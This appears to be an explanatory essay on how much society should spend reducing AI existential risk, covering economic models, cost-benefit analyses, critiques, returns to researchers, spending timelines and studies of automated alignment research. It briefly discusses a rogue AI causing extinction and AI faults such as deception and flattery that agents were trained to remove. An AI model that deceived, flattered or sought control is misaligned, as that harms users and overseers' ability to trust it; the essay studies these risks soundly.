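The scientists who asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety did not derive that figure. Economists have instead asked how much it is worth paying to make a catastrophe less likely, using the method a government uses to decide whether a road needs a crash barrier. For extinction, the method gives very large sums, but it requires several inputs that nobody has measured.

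### A 1 percent risk at $10 million a life

US government agencies decide how much preventing a death is worth using the *value of a statistical life*, which is calculated from what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Researchers estimate this value by asking people what they would pay, or by measuring how much extra employers have to offer for dangerous jobs. Agencies now use values of around $10 million.

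In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones multiplies the $10 million value of a statistical life by a 1 percent risk of death from AI and gets $100,000 per person. Income per head in the United States is about $86,000, so the average American should be willing to give up more than a year's income to remove the risk. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of income.

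Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. The comparison shows only that a rich country will accept a large economic loss to avoid a risk of this size. Jones does not claim that 4 percent was the right amount.

The calculation counts only what people alive today would pay, out of self-interest, for their own survival. It also leaves out how much the spending would reduce the risk. A person who would pay $100,000 to remove the whole risk would pay only $10,000 for a programme that removed a tenth of it.

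### Jones's model

To include effectiveness, Jones built a model of one representative person with an income *y*. The person chooses an amount *x* to spend on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. At the end of a period, ten years in the baseline, humanity either dies out or survives for good. The person maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending *x*, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β reduces that value a little because it lies in the future. The best amount satisfies

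u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is what the person loses by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the value of the extra chance of survival that the dollar buys. The person should keep spending until the two are equal, and should spend nothing if even the first dollar buys too little.

Jones also needs a rule for how spending lowers the risk. If society spends *n* years' worth of GDP in total, his rule amounts to

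δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ⁿ]

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, and φ and ξ are both one half. Spending one year's GDP then cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, spending a second year's GDP cuts it to 0.625 percent, and no amount of spending cuts it below 0.5 percent.

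With these values, Jones finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. He then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
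| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP (more than $310 billion a year in the US) in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," he told Gilson (2026) in an article for Stanford's business school, but he thought it was far more than anyone spends now.

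### When spending is less effective

Jones gives a short rule for when any spending is worthwhile:

ξ × T × W > 1

T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and W is what a person would pay to remove all the removable risk, measured in years of income. In ten years, the rest of an average life will be worth about 120 years of income at today's value. The removable risk is half a percent, so W is 0.005 × 120, or 0.6. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1.

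If spending a year's GDP eliminates only 10 percent of the removable risk instead of 50 percent, the rule gives 0.1 × 10 × 0.6 = 0.6, and the best amount falls from 15.8 percent of GDP to nothing. Dividing the initial risk or the removable share by five has the same effect. In the table, counting a future generation raises the best amount most, and a small removable share lowers it most. But the effectiveness of spending has the least evidence behind it of any input, so errors in it can change the conclusion most.

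The rule also seems to contain a mistake. Removing all the removable risk is worth 0.6 of a year's income. In the baseline, spending a year's income removes half of that risk, a benefit worth 0.3 of a year's income. Paying the same amount in ten yearly instalments does not increase the benefit, yet the rule multiplies it by ten. The baseline result has the same problem. Spending 15.8 percent of $86,000 each year for ten years costs each person about $136,000, but it lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

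Without the extra factor of ten, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero, and it stays zero until the initial risk exceeds roughly 2.4 percent. If the initial risk is 5 percent, the median answer in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the best amount is about 8 percent of GDP a year. These results are recalculated from the version Jones circulated in March 2025. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

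That conclusion could still be right, because the baseline estimate of what money can do is very pessimistic. Jones assumes that halving the removable risk would take a full year of US GDP, about $31 trillion. If a tenth of that were enough, the corrected model would justify spending about 2 percent of GDP a year on a 1 percent risk.

A break-even calculation avoids most of these difficulties. Dividing a programme's cost per person by $10 million gives the reduction in risk that would make it worthwhile. In slides from August 2025, Jones called $100 billion a year "straightforward" to justify. Over ten years that is $1 trillion, or about $2,900 for each of 340 million Americans, so the programme would have to lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.97 percent. A programme costing $1 billion a year would need a reduction of only 0.0003 percentage points.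 Present spending on AI safety is much closer to $1 billion a year than to $100 billion, so some increase would plausibly be worth its cost, though it is harder to say how large the increase should be.

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a different model and also produces very large numbers. It finds that even if the risk is around 1 percent, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate it entirely. No available measure can guarantee that, so the figure is an upper limit on spending rather than a budget.

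### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis of catastrophes

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion from a list of measures a government could pay for. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 percent for an AI catastrophe, 3 percent for an engineered pandemic and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of at least 17 percent a century, or about 1.85 percent a decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

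Their measures include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that searches waste water for new germs, nuclear treaties, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the whole package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
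2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even with cautious choices at each step, and about 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, a life valued at $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

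The 0.1-point reduction is also a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a thousand possible versions of the coming decade and consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. This makes spending far more effective than Jones assumes. In his baseline, with US GDP, lowering the risk by 0.1 points costs about $10 trillion, 25 times the $400 billion cost of Shulman and Thornley's package. Their estimate also covers nuclear war and pandemics, but most of the gap comes from different guesses about how much each dollar reduces the risk.

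The case for spending more is strongest for pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so this argument doesn't depend on predicting anything unprecedented.

AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package and have no such record. Under Shulman and Thornley's most cautious values, that $10 billion is worth spending if it has about a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe during the decade. Someone who thinks the danger is real would easily accept those odds, but this argument supports spending $1 billion a year, not $310 billion.

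### Counting future generations

The longtermist argument for spending also counts everyone who might live in the future, which makes extinction morally far worse than the deaths of everyone alive. On Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save 10 million lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $70 trillion, more than twice the yearly output of the United States.

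Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but think governments should not act on this argument, because many citizens reject its main premise and it justifies far more than its supporters usually ask for. A government that followed it consistently would pay researchers large salaries to abandon technologies that carry even a tiny risk. It would also build isolated underground colonies, and cut pensions, medical care and the arts to pay for them. Voters would remove such a government. Shulman and Thornley add that imposing a policy most citizens reject would be wrong even if it were possible.

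They also think longtermists would lose little by accepting ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because it already justifies the measures most useful against extinction, and each further measure adds less. In their example, there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered germ spreads and a 10 percent chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would reduce it by only 0.25 more. The argument is plausible, but the claim that measures justified by ordinary analysis would achieve "almost" all of the reduction depends on how quickly the gains shrink, which they do not measure.

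Longtermists could still legitimately get more funding by first persuading their fellow citizens that protecting future generations is worth paying for. A government can count what citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments, as it sometimes does for wilderness that most of them will never visit. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year for the sake of future generations, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges, where a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild.

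### How far to trust the inputs

The probabilities in all these calculations are opinions. Jones uses 1 percent, while AI researchers in the survey he cites typically gave 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. But Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, points out that such answers vary with the wording, and quotes critics who think the survey reflects its organisers' worries. Shulman and Thornley also note that researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers to nearly identical questions.

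Uncertainty does not always favour spending less. Lashkari mentions decision rules under which people who distrust their own probabilities plan for the worst case they consider plausible. Under such a rule, someone who thinks the risk is between 0 and 5 percent would plan for 5 percent.

The evidence on effectiveness is worse than the evidence on risk, where surveys can at least record what experts believe. Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar removes, and doing so would be very hard, because a successful programme and an unnecessary one both end without a catastrophe. In his simulations, Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0 and 99 percent of the risk, with every value in that range equally likely. This represents ignorance honestly, but it means that the average of 8.1 percent partly reflects the range he chose.

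Mitigation also covers much more than research. The spending on Covid-19 was mostly lost output from people staying at home, and Jones's examples of mitigation include slowing AI down and building only narrow systems for fields such as medicine. Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing AI risk also affect how AI develops, so their cost would include the value of benefits people would give up. All research and development in the United States takes about 3.5 percent of GDP, so a result of 8 or 16 percent can't be a research budget. Even 1 percent of GDP would employ about a million people at $300,000 each, compared with the roughly 1,100 people McAleese counted in AI safety. The calculations therefore support spending more on safety in general, but they are little help in deciding how much of it should go to research.

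### Do values from small risks apply to extinction?

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from people's choices about car safety and dangerous jobs, where the risks are small and everyone else survives. Jones assumes that everyone dying is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. It might be worse, because it would also end every family, language and unfinished project. But people might be willing to pay less to avoid it, because it seems unreal to them or because they expect to leave nobody behind to grieve.

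In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) tests the assumption against past US spending on asteroid defence. In 2022, NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid to test whether it could deflect a dangerous one. Chevalier estimates that the programme cost about $3 billion and lowered the ten-year chance of an impact that would wipe out the US population by 0.0012 percentage points. That saves about 4,000 American lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million per life. Jones uses $7.5 million per life for the same ten-year horizon.

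If people valued protection from AI at the asteroid rate, Jones's $100,000 per person would fall to about $10,000. But low spending on asteroid defence may be a mistake rather than a considered preference. Chevalier cites a survey in which 60 percent of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority, and suggests that the public has trouble judging whether spending on very unlikely events is adequate. Her estimate is also rough, because she had to guess how far the programme lowered the risk. Jones has the same difficulty with AI.

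Asteroid defence also fits Bostrom's point that countries are tempted to let others pay for global safety, since only the United States and Europe spend much on it. Chevalier expects the temptation to be stronger for AI, because a country that ignores the danger can profit from faster development while others pay for safety. The benefits to Americans alone would justify the cost of Shulman and Thornley's package, so the United States could rationally fund it without help. But they say a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for one country on their cautious values, though worthwhile for several sharing the cost.

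### Does attention to extinction crowd out present harms?

Money spent on preventing extinction might leave less for helping people whom AI is already harming. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues object to the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They argue that making it a priority would divert effort from addressing surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and lost jobs, because governments pass a limited number of laws, researchers have limited time, and people copy one another's concerns.

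They compare the case for extinction research to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the punishment for wrongly disbelieving would be infinite, and an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. They consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely because AI systems depend on people for power, chips and repairs. To operate without people, an AI would need fully automated mines, factories and transport, and people would have many chances to intervene before those existed.

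The comparison with Pascal is a fair objection to the longtermist argument, in which a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk can justify almost any cost, but not to Jones or to Shulman and Thornley, who put a finite value on lives. Jones's model recommends spending nothing when the risk is low enough. The disagreement is about the probability. The *Noema* essay points out that society spends little on asteroids, and anyone who thinks AI is no more dangerous than asteroids should reject Jones's conclusion. But Chevalier puts the yearly chance of an asteroid that might end civilisation at about 1 in 700,000. Jones's 1 percent risk per decade is roughly 700 times as high, so the comparison should not reassure anyone who accepts his figure.

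The objection about limited attention is harder to dismiss, because a parliament's time is limited even if we place a finite value on lives. Richards and colleagues give the example of a law restricting the open release of AI models, which might prevent misuse of a dangerous system but could also make AI companies less transparent and protect monopolies. Research projects compete less directly for money, since a company could pay for more safety research out of its capabilities budget without cutting its work on bias. Some projects also address both present harms and existential risk, and Richards and colleagues agree that research on manipulative AI is useful now and should continue. They oppose making extinction a top global priority, but the world could spend several times more on preventing it than it does today without making it one.

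### Could safety research make the disaster worse?

All the calculations so far assume that more safety spending lowers the expected harm, or at worst does nothing. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that more spending could increase the harm. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her from eventually falling. A kind onlooker should therefore refuse, so that she breaks a few bones instead of dying.

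Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Suppose a failure this year would kill 10,000 people and each further year of progress would multiply the toll by ten (these numbers are invented). Safety measures that delay the first failure by two years would then raise its toll to a million.

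Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt the reply that safety might improve faster than the danger grows and so prevent the failure. They argue that safety depends on fallible programmers and regulators and becomes harder to improve as it nears perfection, while a powerful system can do great damage without being precise. Even if safety keeps up on average, one period in which it falls behind could be enough to cause the failure. In the invented example, safety measures with a 10 percent chance of preventing failure would still leave an expected toll of 900,000.

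The argument is weaker on what happens after the first accident. If developers carry on after an accident that kills 10,000 people, AI will reach the higher level anyway. Refusing the safety measures would then have added an accident without preventing the later one. The philosophers answer that the same reasoning applies each time developers advance AI further, but this helps only if an early accident keeps AI at a lower level afterwards. They admit that they have no decisive argument against someone who thinks that only a large accident would end development for good.

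The second premise is also weaker when the possible damage is already close to its maximum. Once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, delaying a failure further can hardly make it deadlier, and the delay gives people more years of life and more time to find a solution. Cappelen and his co-authors accept that if damage has a maximum, their argument applies only below it, though they suggest that some outcomes could be worse than extinction.

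The third premise is plausible for some research. Training on human feedback made chatbots more obedient and also much easier to sell, which is part of Ngo's complaint about the safety community. In Jones's terms, the effectiveness of such work could be negative, a possibility his simulations exclude. Other projects do not help developers build more powerful systems. For example, a test that detects a dangerous ability gives a company or a government a reason to stop. The philosophers suggest that their argument might support moving money away from only certain kinds of safety work. A funder who took their argument seriously would want to know, before paying for a project, whether it would mainly let developers release more powerful systems sooner.

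## What additional researchers and money buy, and when

Doubling the number of people who work on a problem rarely solves it twice as fast. If the extra people add a lot, the case for giving existential risk a larger share of research is strong, but if they add very little, a few well-chosen people may achieve nearly as much as a large group. Jones's model of spending also has diminishing returns, but he had to guess how quickly they set in.

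### Why each doubling might add the same amount

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the value of research grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. He assumed that a field contains many separate problems, that their difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude, and that hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones.

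Suppose a field has 30 equally valuable problems. Ten would cost $1 million each to solve, ten $10 million each and ten $100 million each. Researchers who start with the easiest solve ten for $10 million, twenty for $110 million and all thirty for $1.11 billion. Each batch of ten costs ten times as much as the one before and is worth the same. If difficulty varies smoothly, the value V of research with total resources *x* is roughly

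V = k ln x

where k is a constant for the field. Doubling the resources adds

k ln(2x) − k ln x = k ln 2

or about 0.69k, however large *x* was to begin with. The marginal return, meaning what one more unit adds, is the slope of this curve, k/x. It halves whenever the field doubles.

AI safety grew from about 400 to 1,100 full-time workers between 2022 and 2025, by McAleese's count. Under the logarithmic rule, another gain of the same size would require growth by the same factor, to about 3,000 people. That means adding about 1,900 people, compared with 700 the first time.

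The rule also quantifies the argument that safety is neglected. In the invented field of 50,000 researchers, 1,000 work on safety and 49,000 on everything else. If k is the same for both groups, an additional safety researcher adds 49 times as much as an additional researcher elsewhere. But k may differ, and someone who thinks safety problems are mostly unsolvable will give safety a much smaller k.

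The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reached a similar rule in 1978 by reasoning in the opposite direction, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges. Rescher observed that scientists made first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while their resources grew exponentially, which is the pattern logarithmic returns would produce. New drug approvals in the United States follow the same pattern, though other factors may have held them back. In Cotton-Barratt's example from medicine, if spending on research rises by 3 percent a year and adds six months of healthy life each decade, every 3 percent increase adds about 0.6 months. On those figures, doubling medical research would add about 14 months.

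### What a one-third share implies

Suppose a company divides a research budget B between safety, which gets *x*, and capabilities, which get the rest. If both have logarithmic returns, the total value is

a ln x + b ln(B − x)

where *a* and *b* measure how much a doubling of each is worth. The company should move money until the last dollar adds the same in both uses, so that

a/x = b/(B − x)

which gives

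x = aB/(a + b)

A one-third share is therefore best if doubling capabilities research is worth twice as much as doubling safety research (b = 2a). Anyone who thinks 2 percent is the right share must believe that doubling everything else is worth 49 times as much as doubling safety research. The best share doesn't depend on the size of the budget.

The formula also shows that the exact share matters less than the dispute over it suggests. If b = 2a, the best share for safety is one third. Starting from 2 percent, raising the share to 10 percent achieves about 70 percent of the possible gain, raising it to 20 percent achieves 93 percent, and overshooting to 50 percent still achieves 92 percent. Someone campaigning for one third should therefore be glad to accept 15 percent.

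All this assumes that faster capabilities research is good and that its value adds to the value of safety. People who think faster capabilities research brings a disaster closer would set *b* at zero or below, so they would put the whole budget into safety and probably want to restrain capabilities research as well.

### Where the rule fails

Extra researchers may add more to a new field than the logarithmic rule predicts. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. The relation was logarithmic in mature fields, but in new ones the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total, so it doubled when the total quadrupled. This would apply to AI safety if it still counts as a new field, though the number of first-rate contributors is only a rough measure of progress.

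Some research is worth little until it is complete. If a safe system needs solutions to ten problems, solving nine may leave it almost as dangerous as before, so most of the benefit comes from solving the tenth. A modest increase in funding could then achieve nothing, even if a larger one could pay for all ten solutions.

Cotton-Barratt excludes fields in which one discovery matters far more than the rest. Even in such a field, a funder who doesn't know how hard the discovery is may face logarithmic returns in expectation. Suppose the discovery could cost anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion, a range of about ten doublings, and each doubling is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. Each doubling then adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success, although only one will turn out to have produced the discovery.

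Sequential work is the hardest to speed up. Suppose a project would take one team 20 years, and half of the work is steps that each depend on the last. With *n* teams it takes 10 + 10/n years, which is 15 years for two teams, 11 for ten and just over 10 for a thousand. If the danger is eight years away, no budget is large enough, but one team that had started 12 years earlier would finish in time. A defender of MIRI made this argument in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, calling its research "probably a highly serial time-sensitive task" that nobody else seemed to be starting. Sequential work is the best reason to think a few early researchers can do something a much larger group can't do later.

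### Ten exceptional researchers or a thousand ordinary ones

Yudkowsky has long argued that the number of researchers matters little. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he said that the way to build AI was to find bright enough researchers and let them work without demanding progress reports. He later wrote that "human science scales ludicrously poorly with increased numbers of scientists". His evidence was that the world seemed to have changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though there were vastly more scientists.

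Chris Hallquist replied in *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* (2013). He agreed that an extra decade usually helps more than extra people, but thought Yudkowsky had exaggerated. Hallquist suggested that people give lone geniuses too much credit, perhaps because a single person in a small band of hunter-gatherers could be responsible for a major achievement. People associate the atomic bomb with Einstein, but the Manhattan Project involved more than 100,000 people. Single-author scientific papers have become rare, and more Nobel Prizes now go to two or three people. Hallquist thought progress was slow because the remaining problems are harder.

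Yudkowsky's observation fits that explanation well. If the number of scientists grows exponentially and returns are logarithmic, progress will be steady even if all scientists are equally able. Hallquist's examples show that modern discoveries need many people, but they are weaker evidence about ability, because a laboratory of forty may still depend on one member.

Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, defended looking for exceptional people on more practical grounds. In his comments on *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, he doubted that MIRI would build most of a safe AI itself. He wanted it to do technical research partly because hard puzzles attract very able young people, some of whom then turn to strategy. Christiano, for example, came to the subject through a puzzle about using cryptography to confine an AI. Muehlhauser also thought that large organisations did not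 look for philosophical skill, so a small one might recruit a surprising share of those who had it. But he suspected that the easiest way to build human-level AI was to "throw a ton of bodies and computing power at the problem", and thirteen years later this looks like the better prediction.

A small team might also be safer. Wei Dai's essay *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* quotes Carl Shulman's argument that such a team can abandon a line of research when its members can't show that it is safe. Dai doubted that they could ever reach the standard of proof this requires. He thought that designing a safe AI would raise several important philosophical questions, and philosophers have almost never settled one to everyone's satisfaction. He worried most that the team would answer one wrongly and think it was right. But he didn't trust a large academic programme either, since impatient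 people could use its results before the safety work was done.

Counts of papers support the belief that output is very unequal. In 1926 Alfred Lotka found that the number of chemists and physicists who had published *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every hundred authors with one paper, about 25 had two and one had ten. Such counts exaggerate differences in ability, because laboratory heads put their names on other people's work and early success brings more money and students.

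Comparing two possible distributions shows how much depends on this. Suppose 1,010 researchers together produce 1,010 units of useful research a year.

| How output varies | Best ten | Other thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 units | 18 units | 992 units |
| The top 20% do 80% of the work, and so on within that 20% | about 530 units | about 480 units |

In the second case, 4 percent of the researchers do 64 percent of the work, and fewer than 1 percent do half of it. If each researcher costs $300,000 a year, the ten most productive do more work for $3 million than the other thousand do for $300 million.

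The funder still has to identify the ten exceptional people. If five of the ten chosen turn out to be ordinary, the group produces only about 270 units. The funder could avoid having to identify them by hiring all 1,010 people, but that costs a hundred times as much. A broad training programme is a cheaper way to find them, so people who believe that ability is very unequal have a reason to want one.

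### Mentors, managers and grants

AI safety now has far more applicants than places. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as the 1,100 full-time workers McAleese counted the year before. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants yet often leave places empty. Perhaps the organisers think very few applicants are good enough, which would fit the view that ability is unequal. Or they may not be able to tell which applicants are good, in which case some of those they reject would have done well.

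Newcomers also need experienced people to supervise them. Suppose 200 of the 1,100 can train others, and each takes on three people a year. The field can then train 600 people a year, however much money it has. A funder could pay for more trainees per mentor, but at some point the trainees would learn mostly from each other and pick up each other's mistakes.

Growing organisations also run short of managers. In interviews for MATS in 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues found that safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted people who could run experiments, but wanted people who could manage and communicate even more. Smaller organisations and the safety teams at large AI companies wanted experimenters most.

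A shortage of grantmakers can also limit what more money achieves. If one person can properly assess 40 applications a year, a funder that receives 2,000 needs 50 assessors, and a larger budget will attract more applications. The funder can instead give bigger grants to groups it already knows, but this favours the existing research direction. Researchers who need large models also can't do much without processors, as Leike's team at OpenAI complained, so a company that hires twice as many safety researchers without giving them more computing may get little more research.

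### Early work and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when an hour of work helps most. The main reason he gave for waiting was what he called *nearsightedness*. People working on a distant danger may choose the wrong danger, focus on the wrong part of the right one, or do something that others would have done anyway. He thought specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

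Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. Changing a movement's course helps more before it has gone far in the wrong direction, and people who learn a skill early can use it for longer. An hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord also mentioned sequential research but was least certain how much it mattered. He recommended that people spend the next decade mostly on setting direction, improving skills and building the movement, and leave most research on specific risks until afterwards. He made an exception for research that would show whether a risk was real or persuade academics to take it seriously.

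Ord based his timetable on surveys in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, and the median leading AI researcher gave it an even chance by 2050. His decade of preparation ended in 2024 and the expected dates have moved closer, so by his reasoning it is now time for direct research. In his later essay, *Broad Timelines*, he argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that people should spread their work across early and late possibilities.

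Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, turned the question into a mathematical model. A funder starts with an amount of money M, which grows at a rate *r*, and spends *x* a year on research. In its simplest form, the model is

dM/dt = rM − x

dR/dt = x^η

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(R − R₀)))

R is the research done so far, and R₀ is the amount needed for a 50% chance of success when human-level AI arrives. A higher *l* makes the chance rise more steeply around R₀. The full model also includes spending to influence AI companies and governments.

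The exponent η sets how quickly returns diminish within a year. Cook and Corlouer use 0.3, so doubling a year's spending increases that year's research by only 23 percent. Spreading a sum evenly over two years therefore produces 62 percent more research than spending it in one, which is a strong reason not to save everything for the end. But invested money grows, so the funder shouldn't spend it all at once either. The table gives the rough share of its capital that a funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

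| Median date for human-level AI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Donors concerned about AI were spending at most about 3 percent. If safety is hard and time is short, a funder has to spend quickly to have any real chance of success. If safety is hard but there is plenty of time, it does better to save until it can afford enough research to reach the point where more research sharply raises the chance of success.

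Several inputs are out of date. Cook and Corlouer started with about $4 billion for AI safety, based on $32.3 billion held by donors linked to effective altruism. Of that, $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed less than three weeks after they published. Removing his fortune lowers the starting amount to about $2.3 billion and the past growth of the donors' money from roughly 20 percent a year to about 6 percent. In the model, slower growth means spending a smaller share each year. But they also used a median date of 2040 from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose list of AGI questions showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system" in July 2026. That is six years away, so the top row of the table, which has the highest recommended spending, is now the most relevant.

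The remaining inputs are also fairly uncertain. The model has about 40 adjustable values, and Cook wrote of his estimates that he had "spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it doesn't properly include research by people the funder doesn't pay. The model also assumes that spending cannot delay dangerous AI.

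In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) calculated that, in the model, a funder who had been nearly certain that AI would arrive at an intermediate date, and then learned that it would come soon, could raise the value of its plan by 40 percent by changing its spending. If the funder instead learned that AI would come late, the gain would be 20 percent.

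### When computers do the research

A funder might also wait because AI systems could soon do much of the research more cheaply. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an early test from April of that year. Two of the company's researchers spent a week working on methods for training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. They closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong one could do. Nine copies of Claude then closed 97 percent of the gap in five days, for about $18,000. But their best method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models.

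Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a broader study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten faults that already had tests, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. For each fault, five AI agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods and trying them on a small model. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents saw their scores but not the test questions, and could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

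The score for a single test was

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean across three to five tests. With two tests, closing half the gap on both gives 50 percent, while closing the whole gap on one and none on the other gives zero. The agents therefore couldn't succeed by fixing only the easiest test.

The agents improved the scores for all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never optimised for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents found something better for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

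The researchers were at a disadvantage because only the agents could keep testing and improving their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead was luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, so the agents' target was very easy to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours to beat it. The size of their lead also depends on which human result is used for comparison. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap while six researchers closed 20 percent on average, but it also says the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues, two of whom list Anthropic as an affiliation, see the contest as evidence that people could design the tests, let agents search for methods, and then improve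 the best ones, rather than as a direct comparison.

They also found that thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. This weakens the case for exceptional researchers, at least on problems where anyone can check the answer. Anthropic had suggested in April that a great many cheap experiments might make up for poor judgement about which ideas to try.

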